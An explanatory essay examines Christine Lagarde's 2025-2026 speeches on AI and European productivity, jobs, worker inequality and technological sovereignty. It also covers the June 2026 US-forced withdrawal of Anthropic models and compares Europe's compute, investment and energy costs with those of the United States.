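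Investors in new technology take more risk than investors in established industries, so they depend more on predictable courts and regulators. Lagarde gave the example of AI prompts, the written instructions given to a model. A firm may spend months perfecting its prompts but cannot patent them. If an employee takes them to a competitor, the firm's main protection is a court that will quickly enforce its contracts and trade secrets. Factory owners face less of this risk because their main assets are physical and harder to take.

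The estimate assumes that the EU average rises to best practice, which would require transforming courts and public administration in many countries. That takes decades, if it happens at all. The figure is also a share, so it could rise partly because other sectors invest less. And countries with good courts tend to be richer and better educated, and both wealth and education encourage firms to use AI. The research supports Lagarde's view that institutions matter more for high-tech sectors than for mature ones, but governments should not expect to gain the full 10 points by reforming their courts.

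Lagarde wants simpler digital rules, but she also wants rules that let firms combine data while protecting personal information. In Bratislava she argued that shared industrial data could become a European advantage, because Europe has many kinds of industry and no single firm has enough data to train a good model alone.

Catena-X, for example, is a data-sharing network for the car industry. A supplier knows the temperature and pressure at which it made each part, and the carmaker knows which parts failed on the road. A model trained on both sets of records could identify the production conditions that lead to failures, which neither company could do alone. Manufacturing-X aims to extend such sharing to other industries.

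The European Health Data Space applies the idea to medicine. Europe's universal health systems hold records on almost the whole population, including people whom private insurers might leave out. The EU regulation requires compatible electronic records and gives researchers access to anonymised or pseudonymised data. It came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on research use apply only from March 2029, so they can contribute little to productivity before the end of the decade.

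Data sharing is the least tested of Lagarde's conditions, and she gave no estimate of how much it would add to productivity. Companies have good reasons not to share, since production data can reveal a firm's costs and weaknesses to its customers. The networks will work best between firms that gain from one another's data but don't compete directly, such as a carmaker and its supplier.

### Jobs and training

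Lagarde said in Frankfurt that between 23% and 29% of workers in Europe are highly exposed to AI. This range does not measure how many of them might lose their jobs, because AI may only help with their work. For job losses, she cited the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. Its researchers estimated in 2023 that about 5% of jobs in advanced economies had high potential for automation, meaning that AI could do most of the tasks. Over 13% had high potential for augmentation, meaning that AI could do some tasks while a person did the rest.

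These shares are already dated, because the ILO researchers used GPT-4, a model released in 2023, to score how well AI could perform each task. AI agents have probably moved some jobs from augmentation to automation since then. Lagarde asked whether the change would come faster than in earlier transitions. She said it was hard to see how massive job reallocation could avoid a major backlash, given Europe's social model and strong job protection.

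So far, the surveys show no such upheaval. Firms that make significant use of AI are more likely than others to be hiring, according to RTÉ's *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now*, a report on an ECB blog post of March 2026. Firms that plan to invest in AI also expect to hire more over the next year than firms without such plans, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). Among firms that use AI, 62% said it had improved their business processes and only 15% mentioned lower labour costs, according to EconoTimes.

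Companies that invest in AI may be hiring because they are growing anyway, and their gains may come at the expense of competitors that cut jobs. Bick and his colleagues partly address this by looking at whole industries, where they found no clear link between AI use and employment. But more than a quarter of German firms told the Ifo Institute, an economic research centre in Munich, that they expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years.

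Lagarde calls for "massive complementary investments in skills", though she does not think everyone has to learn to code. She cites the OECD's finding that most workers exposed to AI will not need specialised AI skills, and that employers in highly exposed occupations most want management and business skills. Workers still have to know what to ask AI for and be able to judge the answer.

In the ECB's 2026 consumer survey, around half of workers said that better training, or a clearer idea of what AI is useful for, could encourage them to adopt it. About half of firms planned to offer AI training within a year.

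### Will AI widen the gap between workers?

Early research suggested that AI would help weaker workers catch up. In the 2023 version of the customer-support study, which Lagarde cited, novice and low-skilled agents became 34% more productive, while the most experienced hardly improved. The AI assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on to everyone else.

She then warned that newer studies of more complex work suggested the opposite, with high performers gaining most and some less productive workers gaining nothing. She cited three papers, one each on scientific research, running a business and investing.

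The paper on scientific research that Lagarde cited no longer counts as evidence for her point. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that an AI tool had nearly doubled the output of the best scientists at a materials company but had done little for the bottom third. In May 2025, about six weeks after Lagarde's speech, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

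In their paper on investing, Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev found that a language model could identify the risks facing a company from transcripts of its calls with investors. They did not compare how much skilled and unskilled investors gained from using the model.

In a field experiment on running a business, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI adviser, based on GPT-4, over WhatsApp and gave the others an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by just over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Both kinds of owners asked for advice, but those who had been doing badly asked about harder problems.

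The result of this experiment is, if anything, worse than what Lagarde warned of. But small businesses in Kenya differ greatly from European offices, and a better model might give struggling owners better answers. Together, the experiment and the customer-support study suggest that AI narrows gaps where it can pass on a proven way of doing a task, and can widen them where users must judge its advice.

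Her warning has some support beyond these papers. Lane said that AI use is uneven across sectors and groups of people, and those who do not use it cannot gain from it directly. But there is much less evidence that AI favours the most capable workers than the three citations in Lagarde's speech implied. If the Kenyan result holds in Europe, the workers most at risk of falling behind will need to learn when to reject AI's advice as well as how to use the tools.

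## Should Europe use AI built elsewhere or build its own?

Even if Europe removed every obstacle inside its borders, most of the leading AI models would still come from American and Chinese companies. Lagarde has changed her view of how much that matters. In April 2025 she wanted Europe to be at the frontier of AI, but by November she wanted it to concentrate on using what others had built. Since September 2026 she has wanted it to produce its own AI too.

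### From the frontier to second mover

In Frankfurt in April 2025, Lagarde said that Europe could no longer be sure of "frictionless access" to technology developed overseas, which strengthened the case for Europe to establish itself at the technological frontier. She did not define the frontier, but her aim presumably included building large European AI models, since she wanted more venture capital for them.

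In Bratislava that November, Lagarde said that Europe's goal "should not be to out-build the leading AI models" but to be a strong second mover, using existing AI across its many industries. She pointed out that the ten largest firms on the American stock market make up about 40% of its value and come from just four sectors, while the EU's top ten make up no more than 18% and come from almost twice as many. A varied economy offers many places to apply AI, though these figures reflect how highly investors value American technology companies more than how many uses Europe has for AI.

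Even then, she did not want Europe to rely entirely on foreign suppliers. She asked for a minimum of European compute (the chips and data centres that run AI) and for rules that enforce open standards. These standards would let a hospital move its records and software from one company's model to another's without rebuilding everything, so it would not be tied to one supplier.

### Why no country can build AI alone

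Lagarde made her fullest case against self-sufficiency in a lecture in Bologna in March 2026. She said that Ford could bring its production together in Michigan in the 1920s, but that no maker of AI chips could do the same. China refines around 90% of critical minerals and rare earths. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. American companies lead in advanced chip design, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacturing. She cited an estimate that giving each major region its own complete chip industry would cost over $1 trillion up front and raise prices by 35% to 65%.

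She also argued that AI developers need a world market. The largest training runs cost close to a billion dollars, while serving one more customer costs almost nothing. A developer that spends $1 billion on training must recover $100 from each of 10 million customers, but only $10 from each of 100 million. She concluded that a national AI champion could not survive on domestic demand.

That conclusion is stronger for France or Germany than for Europe as a whole, since the EU makes up a fifth of the global AI market. The cost of serving customers is also far from zero, because every answer uses chips and electricity. An AI agent that works for hours uses a lot of both, which is one reason companies are building so many data centres.

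Her last argument concerned data. Models learn better from varied material, so rules that keep data inside national borders make them "parochial and brittle".

Lagarde cited an estimate that severe fragmentation could cut world output by up to 7% over a decade, and proposed cooperation in layers, so that if one failed the others would hold. Under her proposal, governments would reform global institutions such as the World Trade Organization, work more closely with allies on supply chains, and agree with rivals on minimum commitments, such as keeping essential inputs flowing during disputes. She also recommended that allies coordinate export controls to stop critical technology from leaking, but three months later an ally's export controls interrupted Europe's access to AI.

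### The loss of access in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the withdrawal as a "wake-up call". A few days after the withdrawal, a possible American "kill switch" was a concern at the G7 summit, according to Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026).

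Lagarde spoke in Venice on 17 June, while the models were still unavailable. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that she called the suspension a reminder of Europe's "profound vulnerability" and said the continent depended on a handful of companies in a single country. In the newspaper's machine-translated English version, she also says that access "was suspended for 90 minutes". That cannot be right if she meant this withdrawal, which lasted nearly three weeks. She may have said that access ended *within* 90 minutes, a difference that could be a single preposition in Italian.

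The episode was a concrete example of a risk she had raised in April 2025. The American government could remove a model that European firms were using, and those firms had no say. Open standards would have helped only a little. They let a customer switch suppliers, but if all the best suppliers are American, a single government can restrict them all.

Europe lost only Anthropic's two newest models, and firms could still use older ones. A European model somewhat behind the frontier would not have replaced what they lost. Such a model would matter much more if the US government cut off American AI altogether, which it has not done.

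Lagarde also called in the Venice speech for global rules on AI modelled on the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, The Next Web reported. That model is hard to reconcile with her wish for European AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and its other members promise not to build nuclear weapons. A similar treaty for the most powerful AI could make Europe's dependence on foreign systems permanent, unless Europe developed its own before signing.

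### The choice she described in Vienna

By September, Lagarde was presenting foreign AI as a threat to Europe's independence. Within a few years, she said in Vienna, AI would screen goods at borders, choose which tax returns to audit, dispatch trains, monitor hospital patients and clear bank payments. A foreign government that withdrew access or changed the terms would affect every sector at once. Stan (2026), in *Lagarde*, quotes her as calling this "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe". A partner could use that leverage in talks on tariffs or digital taxes.

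The "ever" is debatable, because energy also reaches every sector, and Europe depended on oil exporters in the 1970s and on Russia in 2022. But Europe could store oil and gas, and it had time to find other suppliers. Firms cannot store answers from a model that runs in someone else's data centre. The nearest thing to a stockpile is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A foreign government can stop later versions from reaching Europe, but it cannot switch off a copy that a European firm already runs on its own machines.

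Lagarde said this dependence left Europe with an "awkward choice". It could adopt AI slowly because it could not protect its data, and give up growth, or adopt it quickly, depend heavily on others and risk losing the freedom to organise its economy by its own values. She proposed building more European data centres and developing models "good enough" for most tasks to run in them, according to 凤凰网's *拉加德：欧洲再不支棱，小心被中美切断AI供应* (2026), a Chinese account of the Guardian's report. If Europe invested in its own AI, she argued, the threat of a cut-off would lose its force. She also wanted Europe to make itself indispensable in AI supply chains, Ecker reported.

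The choice is less stark than Lagarde made it sound, because a firm can use both. A bank can use a European model for customer records and an American one to write software or summarise public documents. Its dependence on foreign AI then varies by task. Firms need the most protection for systems whose work they could not do by hand for a week.

Lagarde's position changed less in Vienna than it seems. She had worried about access since April 2025, and in Bratislava she had already wanted some European compute and less dependence on single suppliers. In Vienna she added European models, but these need only be good enough, so she was still not asking Europe to surpass the leaders. Her position had changed more between April and November 2025, when she stopped asking for a place at the frontier and settled for Europe being a second mover. In Vienna she kept most of that strategy but no longer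 trusted foreign suppliers to maintain Europe's access.

### How far behind Europe is

The table sets out Lagarde's main comparisons with the United States.

| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI companies, 2018 to 2023 | more than €120 billion | about €33 billion in the EU |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | one in France and one in Britain |
| Share of the world's AI compute | 75% | 5% |
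| Dedicated data centre sites | about four times as many as the EU | about a quarter of the American number |
| Electricity prices for energy-intensive industry, 2025 | less than half the EU price | more than twice the American price |

China, which produced 35 notable models in 2025, was much closer to the United States than Europe was.

The investment figures are old. In Bratislava, Lagarde said that private AI companies worldwide had raised a record $100 billion in the previous year, roughly three times what EU companies attracted in six years. Counting data centre sites makes Europe's position look better than it is, because a site may be a small server hall or a campus that uses as much power as a city. Measured by compute, the US leads Europe fifteen to one. But if the aim is security of supply, a few good European models would be enough, so counting models makes the problem look worse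 than it is.

Who controls the compute matters more than where it is. A data centre in Finland counts towards Europe's 5% even if an American company owns it, and that company must still obey American law. To protect itself against a cut-off, Europe would need data centres that European companies own and can keep running without permission from abroad.

Lagarde said that Europe already has too little data centre capacity to meet its demand, and that on current trends the gap will grow more than sixfold within a decade. She put the cost of closing it at up to €600 billion over ten years. That is up to €60 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the EU's annual output. This is a large sum for private investors, but only about 6% of the more than €1 trillion a year that she said governments will need to spend on climate, innovation and defence.

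According to News.at's *Lagarde und Van der Bellen fordern Kapitalmarktunion für KI* (2026), Lagarde warned that a lack of funding was endangering Europe's technological sovereignty. Austria's president, Alexander Van der Bellen, said at the same event that private money would be decisive because governments have little to spare. Both called for an integrated capital market, which Lagarde has long wanted.

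Money may not be the main obstacle, though, since investors should be willing to pay for more capacity if customers are waiting for it. In Bratislava Lagarde also blamed high energy costs and slow permits, and in Frankfurt she said that data centres' electricity use in Europe would triple by the end of the decade. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses about 876,000 megawatt-hours. If power costs €50 more per megawatt-hour in Europe, its owner pays an extra €44 million a year. That is a significant expense, but such a centre may cost several billion euros to build and fill with AI chips. Waiting years for a permit or a grid connection could cost the owner more, because the chips will be out of date sooner than the building.

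### Does Europe pay for the boom either way?

In Vienna, Lagarde also argued that Europeans' savings finance the AI boom "whether we take part in it or not", Ecker reported. American technology companies now need so much money that they borrow in Europe too, which raises costs for other borrowers and crowds some out, according to 凤凰网. European pension funds also own a lot of American technology shares, so European savers would be hurt if those shares fell.

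There is good evidence that the companies are spending and borrowing heavily. In Venice, Lagarde said American technology investment had passed the level of the dot-com boom and debt had risen with it, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. She added that when share prices and private debt rise sharply together, a financial crisis follows within two years in one case out of seven. But she said private debt growth was still contained, so her evidence does not point to a crisis soon.

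Borrowing in the United States can affect Europe less directly, through interest rates. When companies sell more bonds, they must offer higher yields to attract buyers, which pushes up long-term American rates. Companies that pay for data centres out of profits also push rates up, because they have less cash left to lend. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, since American rates also depend on inflation, government borrowing and what investors expect from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

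Euro rates tend to follow American ones because investors can choose between the two markets. If American bonds pay more, some investors will sell European bonds until those pay more too. The link is loose, because the dollar may rise instead, and because the ECB can set lower short-term rates if the European economy is weak. But euro area governments owe about €14 trillion, so even a rise of 0.1 percentage points would eventually cost them about €14 billion a year.

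So Europe probably does pay something for a boom it does little to shape. But savers who buy the bonds earn the higher interest, and pension funds gain when American technology shares rise. Building AI in Europe would not bring rates down either, because European companies would have to borrow up to €600 billion for their own data centres. Lagarde's argument is a good reason for Europe to get more out of AI, which it could do by using AI more widely, without building any models.

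### What each course would cost

The second-mover strategy predates Lagarde's Bratislava speech, whose notes cite a report by the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, and *The smart second mover*, a July 2025 essay by the economist Luis Garicano. The economic case for the strategy is strong. Developers spend billions on models that competitors overtake within months, and as long as developers compete, customers get better AI at falling prices. A European manufacturer can benefit from this spending for the price of a subscription. If the EU paid for a model that turned out worse and then pressed firms to use it, it would slow the adoption Lagarde wants.

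This strategy makes Europe dependent on foreign suppliers. Some of the profits go abroad, and once firms have rebuilt their work around a supplier's AI, the supplier can charge more. Garicano's side can reply that competition and open standards limit what any one company can charge, but they offer little protection against a foreign government. A better reply is that American companies need Europe too. Lagarde herself said in Bologna that the leading ones earn about a quarter of their revenue in Europe, so a long cut-off would be very expensive for them. But the American government sets export controls, and in June 2026 it was willing to make one of these companies withdraw its best products.

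The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has argued for European capacity in AI models and in the chips, computing, energy, capital and skilled people behind them. In a speech on its website, it points out that European integration began with coal and steel, and calls for more venture capital, data centres and affordable electricity. Much of this would be useful even if European models failed, because European firms could run open-weight models in the same data centres and other industries could use the power lines.

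European models are a riskier investment. A backup model that few people use in normal times earns little money, so it will fall further behind each year. To stay good enough, it needs paying customers, which it will attract only if it is cheaper, more private or better at some tasks than American models. Public administrations, hospitals and banks are the natural first customers because they have the most reason to pay for privacy and would suffer most if access to American models were cut off. Europe already has Mistral, a French AI company that has bought Emmi AI, a start-up from Linz.

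Europe could also protect itself by becoming indispensable. Lagarde's example was ASML, whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. At the Vienna event, Sabine Herlitschka, who heads the Austrian arm of the chipmaker Infineon, said that Europe should not be afraid to demonstrate such strengths. ASML's machines already exist, unlike a European rival to the American models, and the possibility of losing them might make Washington hesitate. But Europe would find it hard to withhold the machines, because it needs the chips that TSMC makes with them, and ASML relies on a plant in San Diego for their light sources.
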